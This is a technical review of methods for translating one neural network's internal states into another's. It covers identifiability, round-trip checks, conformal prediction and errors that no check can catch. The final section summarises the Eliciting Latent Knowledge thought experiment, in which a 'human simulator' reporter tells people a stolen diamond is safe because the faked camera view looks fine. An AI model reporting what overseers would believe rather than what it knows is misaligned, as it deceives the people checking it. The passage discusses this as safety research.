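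Researchers first analysed this ambiguity for methods that learn without any pairs. CycleGAN, for example, learns to turn pictures from one collection into pictures resembling another, and requires that translating a picture there and back recovers the original. In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) studied solutions that meet both requirements perfectly. They proved that rearranging the source pictures before translation, and reversing the rearrangement after the return, gives another perfect solution if the rearrangement leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. They also proved that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement. In experiments, they found that a network trained to translate a collection to itself could learn one of these rearrangements instead of leaving each picture unchanged.

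So it may not help to combine the round trip with a check that translations resemble the target model's own states. If the target model's third coordinate is +2 as often as −2, flipping its sign produces states that resemble the model's own as closely as the correct translations do.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, found the same ambiguity in maps between neural networks. They proved that when all the maps are linear, training for accurate round trips only makes each map keep its own model's main directions of variation. The matrix R that connects the two models can still be any invertible matrix, so the training does not align them.

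The experiments used sparse autoencoders, which represent a state as a few active features and then rebuild the state from them. Translation meant extracting features from one vision model's state and rebuilding another model's state from those features. The translations scored 0.728 on an average of five quality measures after training on paired images, and 0.072 after training on reconstruction and round trips without pairs.

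Dhimoila and colleagues then measured round trips using R², which is 1 for a perfect return. Most of their models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, including ones that translated badly. The model that had learned to translate from pairs had the quality score of 0.728 but a round-trip R² of only 0.121. One possible reason is that its return trip extracted features from translated states, which differ from the real states used to train the feature extractor. These R² values are averages for whole models, so a high round-trip error might still identify the worst queries for a given map. But they are good evidence against choosing between maps by how well states return.

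Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*, showed that the relation between two sets of internal states can be consistent without being correct. They trained one network on two encodings of the same recorded human movements, with separate input and output layers for each encoding. Training for accurate round trips between the encodings left the two sets of states almost unrelated when compared directly. A search for a clip's counterpart among 4,384 clips succeeded 0.09% to 0.16% of the time, where chance was 0.02%. After they fitted a linear calibration on 20,942 paired clips, the search succeeded 99% of the time. The training had produced a regular relation but had not given matching movements similar states. The calibration accounts for some of the 99%, since it reached about 74% even with untrained networks.

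Including paired clips in training had a much larger effect on the direct comparison. With 64 pairs, the search succeeded 88% to 90% of the time without calibration, and with 16 pairs it succeeded 62% to 76% of the time.

### How one anchor can settle the translation

A single anchor pair is sometimes enough to identify the right map. Suppose the third coordinate is spread evenly around zero and only two maps remain possible, one that keeps its sign and one that flips it. The maps agree only at zero, so an anchor pair where that coordinate isn't zero rules one of them out.

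Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It applies to curved maps in many dimensions, and requires the following:

- The true map is smooth and invertible, and it determines the target state completely.
- The fitted map is invertible and reproduces the target distribution exactly.
- For each source coordinate, some group of target coordinates has that source coordinate as its only common influence.
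- Among the maps that meet the other requirements, the fit selects one in which target coordinates depend on as few source coordinates as possible.
- The way the true map's slopes vary across the data meets a technical condition that excludes degenerate cases.
- At least one anchor pair is available, drawn at random from the source distribution and free of noise.

The fitted map then equals the true one, except possibly on a set of source states with probability zero. In the proof, the limited dependence between coordinates first rules out every alternative except those that reorder the coordinates and transform each one separately. Matching the distribution leaves only a finite number of these. Each remaining wrong map agrees with the true one only on a set of states with probability zero, so a randomly drawn anchor almost certainly rules it out. None of this holds exactly in practice, but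 Shrestha and colleagues report that up to ten pairs usually suffice for sensible results on 128-by-128-pixel images.

The theorem has limited use for language models' states. A rotation in thousands of dimensions generally makes every target coordinate depend on every source coordinate, so no group of target coordinates has a single common influence. The simple Procrustes maps that work well between many models would therefore violate the third requirement. Query B violates the first, because its source state doesn't determine its target. The theorem guarantees nothing for a query outside the support, like Query A, because the fitted map has to be right only where the source distribution has probability.

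### Going through a third model

A related check translates the query from model A to model C both directly and through model B, then measures how far apart the two results are in C's space. This requires anchors for a third model and fitted maps from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. It doesn't require a backward map or running B or C on the query.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two routes for several trios of image-and-text models. On three collections of images, the route through the middle model was almost as accurate as the direct map, and sometimes more accurate. It could also connect two models for which no direct map had been fitted. Because they tested whole collections, the results show that rotations combine well on average, but not whether disagreement between the routes identifies individual bad translations.

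In the small example, whether the three-model check catches the error depends on the kind of map. Suppose all three models have identical states on every input, and we fit all three maps with ridge on the original four anchors. The direct route sends Query A to (0.476, 0, 0), and the route through B sends it to (0.454, 0, 0). Every map deletes the third coordinate, so both results are about 2 away from the true target but only 0.02 apart. The three-model check therefore misses an error that the round trip catches.

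Procrustes has the opposite pattern. If the software chooses the sign of the third axis at random for each map, the two routes disagree about Query A half the time, by a distance of 4. The round trip with a transposed map could never detect the wrong sign. But we can't tell from a disagreement which of the three maps is wrong, and the routes can agree even when the direct map is wrong.

Some errors also cancel between the routes. If the maps from A to C and from B to C both end with the same unwanted change of C's space, both routes reach the same wrong state. A change of B's space that the second map undoes affects neither result. Fitting all three maps on the same inputs makes such agreement more likely. With fewer anchors than coordinates, least squares reproduces the anchors exactly, including their noise, and the two routes agree on every query in the anchors' span. Using separate anchors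 for each map would make the comparison more informative, though two maps may still share an error because they use the same penalty or because their source states lack the same information.

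## Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

Distance, disagreement and round-trip error can rank queries by how suspicious they are, but they don't give the likely size of a translation error. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s, holds some anchors out of the fit, measures the map's errors on them, and uses those errors to draw a region around each new translation. The region contains the true target state with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for any map, good or bad, but only if new queries resemble the held-out anchors, so it doesn't cover queries outside the support.

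### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Divide the anchors at random into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the map g on the fitting set.
3. Translate the source state of each of the n calibration anchors and measure the distance to its true target state.
4. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest as the radius, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the share of misses allowed.
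5. For a new query q, draw a ball with this radius around g(q).

With 99 calibration anchors and 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. The new query's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted. It has a 90% probability of falling in the first 90 places, where it is no larger than the radius. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general proof that coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With only eight calibration anchors, k would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so the radius would be infinite.

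The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn. With 99 calibration anchors, the share of future queries covered varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so an unlucky set could give 85%. With 1,000 anchors, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Suppose the small example has 99 calibration anchors whose source states are spread evenly over the disc of radius 1 in the plane of the original four anchors, and that each anchor's target state is identical to its source state. The ridge map's error is 4.8% of a state's length, so the 90th smallest error is about 0.045. Every translation gets a ball of this radius, including the translations of Queries A and B, which are off by 2.

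The radius is the same for every query, so it measures the quality of the map but can't be used to flag a particular query. With a tolerance of 0.25, a radius of 0.045 means at least 90% of ordinary translations are good enough to use.

Unlike the other three checks, this one measures errors like Query B's, because it uses the true target states of held-out anchors. Suppose the target model adds the hidden feature, which moves the third coordinate to 2, on 20% of ordinary inputs. Then about 20 of the 99 calibration errors are close to 2, which makes the radius close to 2 as well. If the feature appears on only 5% of inputs, the radius stays at about 0.046, and these large errors fall within the 10% miss rate that the method allows.

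### Scaling the radius by predicted difficulty

An adaptive version gives harder queries a larger ball. It needs a difficulty score σ(x) that depends only on the source state, such as a distance score or the output of a model trained to predict the error. One divides each calibration error rᵢ by the difficulty of its source state xᵢ:

aᵢ = rᵢ / (σ(xᵢ) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a* is the k-th smallest of these ratios, the radius for a query q is

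R(q) = a* × (σ(q) + ε)

Average coverage is still at least 90% even if the difficulty score is poor, as long as the score was fitted without using the calibration anchors. But a poor score makes the balls for individual queries too large or too small.

In the small example, the difficulty score can be the square root of leverage, with ε set to zero. The ratio is then 0.069 for every calibration anchor.

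| State | Translation error | Fixed radius | Adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0), true target the same | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| (3, 0, 0), true target the same | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| Query A | 2.00 | 0.045 | 0.44 |
| Query B | 2.00 | 0.045 | 0.02 |

The adaptive ball just reaches the true target of (3, 0, 0), which the fixed ball misses. For Query A, the radius grows to 0.44, so a user who rejects translations with a radius above the tolerance of 0.25 would reject this one. But the ball still falls far short of the true target, because the calibration anchors contain no errors from the direction that the map deletes. The adaptive radius can be a useful warning for an off-support query even when it is too small.

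### A novelty test with a known false-alarm rate

Conformal methods can also turn any novelty score into a test with a controlled rate of false alarms. If larger scores are more suspicious, the query's p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

If a query is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the probability that p ≤ t is at most t. Flagging every query with p ≤ 0.05 therefore raises false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary queries, on average. The test uses only source states, so it can be calibrated on many more inputs than there are anchors, provided those inputs are ordinary and were not used to fit the score.

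With leverage as the score, Query A and (3, 0, 0) both score higher than all 99 calibration anchors above, so each has p = 1/100, the smallest p-value possible with 99 anchors. About three quarters of the anchors have higher leverage than Query B, so its p-value is about 0.75. A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the translation has a 1% chance of being right, and the test isn't guaranteed to catch any particular share of novel queries.

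Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that p-values are correlated when queries share one calibration set. If that set contains too few high scores, every query's p-value tends to be too low. With n calibration cases, the correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but it matters when they are combined to test whether a whole batch of queries is ordinary. With Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many queries as calibration cases and both numbers are large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged queries, remains valid on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for all but a chosen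 small share of calibration sets.

### Why coverage can't hold for each query

A method can achieve its promised average coverage and still fail completely for some group of queries. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of the patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A patient would want 95% coverage for people with their own characteristics.

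No method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If source states vary continuously, a small enough neighbourhood of the query probably contains no calibration anchor. The relation between source and target states could change abruptly inside that neighbourhood without visibly affecting the data. A method that guarantees coverage there, whatever the relation, must therefore allow for target states that are arbitrarily far away. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that the regions such a method produces must have infinite expected size at almost every such query.

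Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Raising the overall coverage to 1 − αδ achieves this crudely, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, that group would still have enough coverage. They proved that no method can do essentially better. With 99 calibration anchors, guaranteeing 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the queries requires 99% coverage overall, so the radius becomes the largest of the 99 errors.

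Conformal prediction can give useful guarantees for groups specified in advance. For example, one could calibrate separately on maths problems and legal questions, given enough anchors of each kind. Smoothness assumptions can also help, because they rule out abrupt changes near a query.

### Weighting the calibration anchors

Even average coverage can fail when the queries change. If one query in ten is like Query A and the ball always misses it, coverage falls from 90% to 81%. Tibshirani and colleagues measured such a drop in real data on aircraft wing noise. When they sampled some test conditions more often than others, coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%.

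Their remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new data. The weight w(x) is the probability density of x in the new data divided by its density in the calibration data. If 10% of the calibration anchors but half of the new queries are legal texts, each legal anchor gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, while the others get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The share of the total weight that belongs to calibration anchor i is

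pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(q))

and the query's own share has w(q) on top instead. The radius is the smallest value for which the anchors with errors up to that size hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The query's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

Coverage on the altered wing data returned to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. Coverage varied more across random splits than it did without the shift, because unequal weights reduce the calibration set's effective size.

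Pournaderi (2026) explains in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* that the region becomes infinite once the query's share of the total weight exceeds α. The calibration anchors then hold less than 1 − α of the weight together, so no finite radius can cover the required share. If each of the 99 calibration anchors has a weight of 1 and α is 0.1, this happens when the query's weight is above 11, since 11/(99 + 11) = 0.1.

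Outside the support, the density of the calibration data is zero, so the weight is undefined. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that new data never falls where the calibration distribution has no probability. For a query outside the support, the only valid output is to abstain. An infinite region would contain the true target state, but only because it contains every state, so returning one amounts to abstaining.

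Software that caps the estimated weights may not abstain automatically on a foreign query. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights with a classifier trained to tell new cases from calibration cases. If the classifier gives a case a probability P of being new, the estimated weight is P/(1 − P). One type of classifier gave a probability of exactly 1 about 2% of the time, which made the weight infinite. They therefore capped the probability at 0.99, which limits the weight to 99. With 1,000 calibration anchors of weight 1, a query with a weight of 99 has only 9% of the total weight, and it gets a finite ball instead of a warning even if it is completely foreign.

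### The cost of large shifts

Weighting works badly when the new data differs greatly from the calibration data, even if the true weights are known. Pournaderi shows that n weighted calibration cases can be equivalent to as few as n/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones, where 1 + χ² is the average squared weight over the calibration distribution. If the states are normally distributed and their mean shifts by μ standard deviations, 1 + χ² equals e^(μ²). A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 20 independent directions gives μ² = 5, so 1,000 anchors could be equivalent to as few as about seven. Twenty directions is within the range that Armstrong and colleagues estimated for language models' states.

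In one of Pournaderi's simulations, with 500 calibration cases and χ² close to 500, 37.8% of the regions were infinite. Compressing the inputs to one well-chosen number before computing the weights reduced that share to 8.0%. Average coverage was then 92.3%, for a target of 90%. This compression works if the discarded directions have no effect on the outcome.

Compression can also hide a shift, as Pournaderi demonstrates with two inputs that look identical after compression. One has outcomes centred on 0 and the other on 3. The calibration data contains both equally often, but the new data contains only the first. The compressed inputs have the same distribution in both sets, so every weight is 1 even though the distribution of outcomes has changed. No weight computed from the compressed input can correct for this change.

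Translation has the same problem because a source state is a compressed version of the input. Weighting assumes that a given source state has the same distribution of target states in the new data as in the calibration data. If the feature behind Query B appears on 5% of the calibration inputs and 30% of the new ones, but the distribution of source states is the same, the weights stay at 1 and coverage falls from 90% to about 66%.

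Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, tested weighting on predictions about molecules. They calibrated on ordinary molecules and tested on the 15% farthest from the average, as measured by chemical fingerprints. Their method limits how large each weight can be. A selective version also rejects the half of the test molecules with the least support in the calibration data. This table gives the average gap between actual and intended coverage, for targets from 50% to 90%:

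| Property predicted | No weighting | Weighting | Weighting, half rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (AMES) | 16.6 points | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain (BBB-Martins) | 42.4 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Affects the heart (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Inhibits HIV (HIV) | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Abstention helped on all five properties, but a 21-point gap on BBB-Martins is still a failure. Laghuvarapu and colleagues fixed the rejected share at half for every property, though some datasets may have needed more rejections and others fewer.

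### New mixtures of familiar data

A milder shift occurs when the new data comes from the same domains as the calibration data, but in different proportions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that doesn't require knowing these proportions. The method trains a classifier to estimate which domain each query comes from, then weights the calibration errors from each domain by that domain's estimated probability. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is imperfect, as long as its probabilities are right on average within every mixture of domains that might occur.

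They tested this on 100 random mixtures of photographs from 26 domains, with a target coverage of 95%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered less than 95% in some mixtures, while the weighted versions reached the target in all of them. Using the hardest domain's radius everywhere also gave enough coverage, but made the regions much larger than necessary.

A third version works without domain labels. It keeps the calibration cases most similar to the query and gives the closest ones the most weight. It came close to the target in most mixtures. On language tasks, it also detected a model's false answers at a steadier rate as the mix of trivia questions and maths problems changed.

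None of these methods is designed for a query from a new domain. A domain classifier has to divide its probability among the domains it knows, so a legal question would get a radius based on, say, trivia and maths. The similarity weights have the same weakness. With cosine similarity and the other settings used for the photographs, a query at right angles to every calibration case the method keeps has only about four times the weight of each case. If the method keeps 80 or more cases, the query's share of the total weight is below 5% and it gets a finite region.

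### Calibrating through a translation map

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) uses a translation map to supply calibration data. Suppose a classifier works on images from a new sensor, but all the labelled images come from an old one. Both sensors have also captured some of the same scenes, without labels. Doula fits a map on these paired images, uses it to translate the labelled images to the new sensor's domain, and calibrates the classifier on the results. The classifier then returns a set of possible labels for each new image, and the set should contain the right label 90% of the time.

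Such a method needs an assumption about how the translated images relate to the real ones. Doula proves that if no such assumption is made, any procedure that guarantees coverage without labelled target images must sometimes return sets so large that they are almost useless. With 100 classes and 90% coverage, the average set contains at least 90 classes in the worst case.

The method assumes that a harmful mismatch will also affect the classifier's confidence. It compares the distributions of the classifier's uncertainty on translated and real images, takes the largest gap in the direction that would make real images harder, and adds an allowance for sampling error. Subtracting the result, δ⁺, from α makes the prediction sets larger. If δ⁺ exceeds α, the method sets α to zero and uses the largest calibration score.

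Translation alone was usually good enough. Its coverage was more than 1 percentage point below that of a comparison calibrated on real target labels in only 11 of 328 tests. In those 11, its coverage averaged 87.9%. The correction raised this to 97.8% but made the sets 1.82 times as large. For a map from radar images to ordinary colour images, δ⁺ was 0.32. The correction raised coverage from 89% to over 99% and the average set size from 1.04 to 2.51 labels. The theorem guarantees only 68% coverage at that value of δ⁺, so the observed coverage was due more to the method being conservative than to its guarantee.

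The new images in these tests are real images from the target sensor, and only the calibration images are translated. This is the reverse of using a map to avoid running the target model. The confidence check also compares whole collections, so one bad translation among thousands would hardly affect it. Doula acknowledges that a shift that does not affect the classifier's confidence is very hard to detect without target labels.

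### A test on galaxies

*Do Astronomical Foundation Models Know When They Will Fail?* (2026) applies conformal prediction directly to translated states. Its inputs are observations of the same object by two instruments, and it tests how well the embedding of one observation predicts the embedding of the other. The three pairs of surveys are:

- Legacy Survey to HSC, both of which photograph the sky from the ground. HSC (Hyper Suprime-Cam) takes sharper pictures.
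- HSC to JWST, the James Webb Space Telescope.
- SDSS to HSC, where the SDSS (Sloan Digital Sky Survey) data are spectra, which record an object's brightness at each wavelength.

The image embeddings came from several sizes of AstroPT, a model trained on galaxy images, and from four families of general image models: DINOv2, ConvNeXt, I-JEPA and ViT. The researchers scaled every embedding to length 1 and fitted three kinds of translator: ridge regression, nearest-neighbour regression and support-vector regression, which can fit curves. The ridge errors for the largest AstroPT model, with 850 million parameters, were typical of the AstroPT family in being lower than those of the general models:

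| Survey pair | Objects used for fitting | Average error, AstroPT-850M | Correlation of predicted with true error, all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Survey to HSC | 100,000 | 0.107 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| HSC to JWST | 1,500 | 0.179 | −0.06 to 0.42 |
| SDSS to HSC | 2,000 | 0.168 | about 0 |

Coverage with a fixed radius was close to its target of 80%, 90% or 95% for all three survey pairs and all three translators. This was true even for SDSS to HSC, where none of the ridge or nearest-neighbour translations did significantly better than a random pairing of the objects. Coverage can be close to target for a poor map because the radius adjusts to whatever errors the map makes. Good coverage is therefore evidence that the calibration works, but judging the map requires looking at the radius.

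The models also missed different objects. For HSC to JWST at 90% coverage, two AstroPT models of different sizes shared 61% to 68% of the objects that at least one of them missed, but the overlap with most other model families was much smaller. The failures therefore depended on the model as well as on the galaxy.

The correlations in the last column come from a second ridge model, trained to predict the size of the translation error from the source embedding alone. It worked moderately well for every model tested on Legacy Survey to HSC. On HSC to JWST, the correlation was 0.42 for the largest ViT and 0.37 for the AstroPT model with 95 million parameters, but −0.06 for the smallest DINOv2 model. It failed on SDSS to HSC, which is not surprising if the translation map had learned almost nothing about individual objects.

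Where the difficulty prediction worked, the adaptive radius improved coverage of the objects predicted to be hardest. Among the quarter of Legacy Survey objects with the highest predicted difficulty, coverage for AstroPT-850M rose from 86.3% with a fixed radius to 90.5% with the adaptive one, against a target of 90%. For AstroPT-95M, it rose from 84.3% to 90.4%. On HSC to JWST, the gain was about 13 percentage points for the largest ViT and 8 for AstroPT-95M. On SDSS to HSC, the objects predicted to be difficult also got larger balls, but coverage did not consistently improve.

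Silent failures are objects with a low predicted difficulty but a large error. For AstroPT-850M on Legacy Survey to HSC, the study compared them with similar objects that were easy to translate and found no significant difference in brightness, apparent size or nearest-neighbour distance. By contrast, objects that the fixed radius missed but the adaptive radius covered had a greater nearest-neighbour distance than the easy ones, by a median of 0.0183. For silent failures, the difference was 0.0006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0001 to 0.0011. This interval rules out a difference as large as the other group's. The interval for brightness was much wider, so a real difference in brightness remains possible.

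The nearest-neighbour distance seems to be between embeddings, since its values are small and have no units. If so, a distance check would help with the predictable failures but miss the silent ones. Image sharpness didn't fully explain the failures either. Blurring the HSC images to match the Legacy Survey's sharpness removed only some of the visible differences between the two images of an object.

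In this study, an object counts as silent if one linear predictor of difficulty misses it. A better predictor might catch some of these objects, but others may be undetectable because the first image lacks something that the second one shows.

The results need some care when applied to maps between two models. For both pairs of imaging surveys, the same encoder processed the pictures from the two instruments, so the map connected two views of an object within one model's state space. Only the SDSS to HSC map connected different encoders, and that translation barely worked. The test objects also came from the same pool as the anchors, so exchangeability held and the silent failures occurred inside the support, where a novelty alarm is unlikely to go off. The study has no equivalent of Query A.

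## Errors that trigger no warning

Query B has passed every check so far, but its translation is off by 2 because the source state, (0.5, 0, 0), lacks a feature that the target state contains. A better detector of the same kind couldn't have caught this error, because an ordinary input can produce exactly the same source state. Other errors go undetected for different reasons, and some are easier to fix.

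### Two inputs with the same source state

Let s(u) be the source state for an input u, and t(u) the target state. Suppose that two inputs u and v have the same source state q, but their target states are a distance D apart. Any translation map g returns a single vector for q, and by the triangle inequality

‖g(q) − t(u)‖ + ‖g(q) − t(v)‖ ≥ D

so at least one of the two errors is D/2 or more. In the small example D is 2, so one error must be at least 1, which is four times the tolerance of 0.25.

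Detectors have the same limit. Distance scores, ensemble spread, round-trip error and the conformal radius depend only on q and on things fixed beforehand, such as the anchors and the fitted maps, so each method gives u and v the same score and must flag both or neither.

More anchors can even increase the share of translations whose error exceeds the tolerance. Suppose that a share p of the inputs with source state q have the hidden feature. The average squared error of any map at q is then at least p(1 − p)D². As anchors are added, a flexible map fitted by least squares approaches this minimum by returning a weighted average of the two targets. If p is 20%, a map that always returned 0 for the third coordinate would be right for 80% of these inputs. The fitted map returns 0.4 instead, which is off by 0.4 for inputs without the feature and by 1.6 for inputs with it, so the error now exceeds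 the tolerance for every input with state q.

Two inputs rarely produce exactly the same state in a large network, but overlapping groups of states limit detectors too. Compare the source states of well-translated inputs with those of badly translated ones, and let Δ be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of states. A detector that flags a share a of the good cases can flag at most a + Δ of the bad ones. Its AUROC is therefore at most

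½ + Δ − Δ²/2

which is 0.595 when Δ is 0.1. This holds for any detector that reads only the source state, even one trained on labelled translation errors.

### Information that would separate them

The raw input always contains the missing information, because the target model computes its state from that input. One could train a classifier on the input text, using the translation errors of held-out anchors as labels. The classifier would only have to recognise inputs with the hidden feature, which may be much easier than predicting the whole target state. In the worst case, this recognition task is as hard as running the target model.

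Reading other layers helps if the source model computed the feature and later discarded it. In a language model, the first-layer states of all the tokens together identify the text, so a detector that reads them has as much information as one that reads the raw input. A single token's state from a late layer may contain far less.

Running the target model on a random sample of queries gives their true target states. Comparing those states with the translations shows how often these errors happen, but it identifies bad translations only within the sample. Some of the galaxies whose translations failed without triggering a warning may be cases like Query B.

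### Errors that more evidence could reveal

Even when the source state does determine the target state, an error can go unflagged.

The true map may bend between the anchors. Suppose it cubes the first coordinate, which leaves the four original anchors unchanged. The ridge map sends (0.5, 0, 0) to (0.476, 0, 0), but the true target is (0.125, 0, 0), an error of 0.35. The source state is the same as Query B's, so its leverage, ensemble spread and round-trip error are just as low, but here a single held-out anchor at (0.5, 0, 0) would expose the problem. Adding that anchor to the fit would reduce the error only to 0.31, because a linear map can't follow the curve. Random anchors can also miss a narrow bend. If the bend affects 0.1% of ordinary queries, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random anchors all miss it.

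All the candidate maps may share a consistent relabelling. Suppose the third coordinate is spread evenly around zero, and every candidate was fitted without pairs and reverses that coordinate's sign. The state (0.5, 0, 2) becomes (0.5, 0, −2), an error of 4. Distance scores are low because the source states used for fitting cover that direction. The candidates agree, the translations look like real target states, and translating back to the source undoes the reversal. Checking one true pair would reveal the error. With paired anchors, a relabelling can survive only where the anchors don't constrain the map, and a distance check will often flag queries there.

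A translation may also be close to the true state and still be unusable. Suppose the true state is (10, 0, 0.1), the translation is (10, 0, −0.1), and the target model's next layer uses only the sign of the third coordinate. The error of 0.2 is within the tolerance and the cosine similarity is 0.9998, but the next layer does the opposite of what it should. This is not strictly silent divergence, because the translation error is small, but the user still gets a wrong result.

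| Method | Same source state, different targets | True map bends between anchors | Relabelling shared by all candidates | Close but unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the anchors | Missed | Depends on the distance to the nearest anchor | Depends: caught only in directions the anchors don't cover | Depends: a check on the translated state can catch a wrong length |
| Disagreement among maps | Missed | Depends: missed if all the maps are linear | Missed | Missed |
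| Round-trip error | Missed | Depends: missed if both maps bridge the gap in the same way | Missed | Missed |
| Conformal prediction | Depends: the radius grows if such errors are common | Depends: the radius grows if enough held-out anchors fall in the bend | Depends: caught if it affects held-out anchors | Depends: caught if calibration measures the target model's output instead of distance |

Conformal prediction has no outright "missed" because it uses true target states, but a large radius doesn't identify the queries that go wrong.

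### The Pythia experiment

The clearest measured case of translations that are close but unusable is an experiment Zhang and Xin published in June 2026. They used two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, that split text into the same tokens. A linear map translated states from two thirds of the way through the smaller model to the same relative depth in the larger one. The translated states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the larger model's actual states, and the map explained 88% of the variance in those actual states after they were scaled to length 1.

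The test was 396 questions that require combining several facts from a passage. Zhang and Xin changed the larger model's states in various ways while it read the passage and question, and counted the answers that contained the correct word or phrase:

| Change to the larger model's states | Share of answers containing the correct one |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0884 |
| Replaced with its own states, by the same method | 0.0884 |
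| Small translated vector added | 0.0926 |
| Partly replaced, at a strength of 0.3 | 0.0488 |
| Replaced with translated states | 0.0025 |
| Replaced with translated states, corrected for length | 0.0076 |
| Replaced with translated states from other questions | 0.0059 |
| Replaced with zeros | 0.0025 |
| Replaced with random vectors of the right length | 0.0000 |

The model got about 35 questions right by itself and about 3 with length-corrected translations. The slight gain from adding a small translated vector could be due to chance.

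Translated states from the wrong question did almost as well as those from the right one. The difference is less than one question in 396, which is too small to support Zhang and Xin's conclusion from this control that the information specific to each question matters.

The experiment covers one pair of small models at one depth, on one task that the larger model already did badly. It was also a poor test of whether translated states can help, because the larger model had already read the whole passage. Even when it was given the smaller model's written notes in place of the passage, it scored only 0.0833. The harm from replacement is much harder to explain away, but it is not universal, since the translators built by Lee, Song and colleagues preserved 95% of their target models' accuracy. Each pair of models and each use needs its own test of whether a similarity of 0.97 is good enough.

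### Similar states on failed problems

Two models can also have similar states when both are wrong. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models from eight families 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs. CKA is 1 if the arrangements differ only in rotation and overall scale. Averaged over the 91 pairs of 14 models, CKA was higher on problems that at most 4 of the models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least 10 solved (0.830).

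The pattern is less general than those averages suggest. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 for science, 0.084 for truthfulness and only 0.007 for common sense. In maths it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed at it must work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

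CKA averaged 0.951 when two models gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same one, so agreement between models doesn't account for the similarity. It was highest, at 0.959, when both were wrong. Usama and Chang suggest, based on a correlation, that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which makes their states more alike.

The absolute CKA values should be read with caution. Models with random weights had a higher average CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. The values for trained models also depend heavily on the choice of layers. Usama and Chang report 0.917 for deep layers in one analysis and 0.274 for the layers after a model's decision in another, and these two figures are hard to reconcile.

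CKA describes a whole collection of states and doesn't measure the error of any single translation. But if two models' states are most alike on problems that both get wrong, translation may well be most accurate on those problems. The translated state would then pass every check, because the translation is accurate, and the target model would make its usual mistake.

### Direct translators and human simulators

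*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. Its reporter translates the predictor's internal state into answers to people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases they can check, and two very different reporters fit all of them. The direct translator answers according to what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator answers according to what a person watching the video would believe. They differ when a thief takes the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera, because the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe. Unlike in Query B, the source state contains the missing information, since the predictor has to take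 the fake picture into account to forecast the video. But collecting more labels doesn't help, because people would label the faked video wrongly too. When both models are neural networks, one can check which translation is right by running the target model. That check fails here because the target model is a person's understanding, and the person would make the same mistake as the human simulator.

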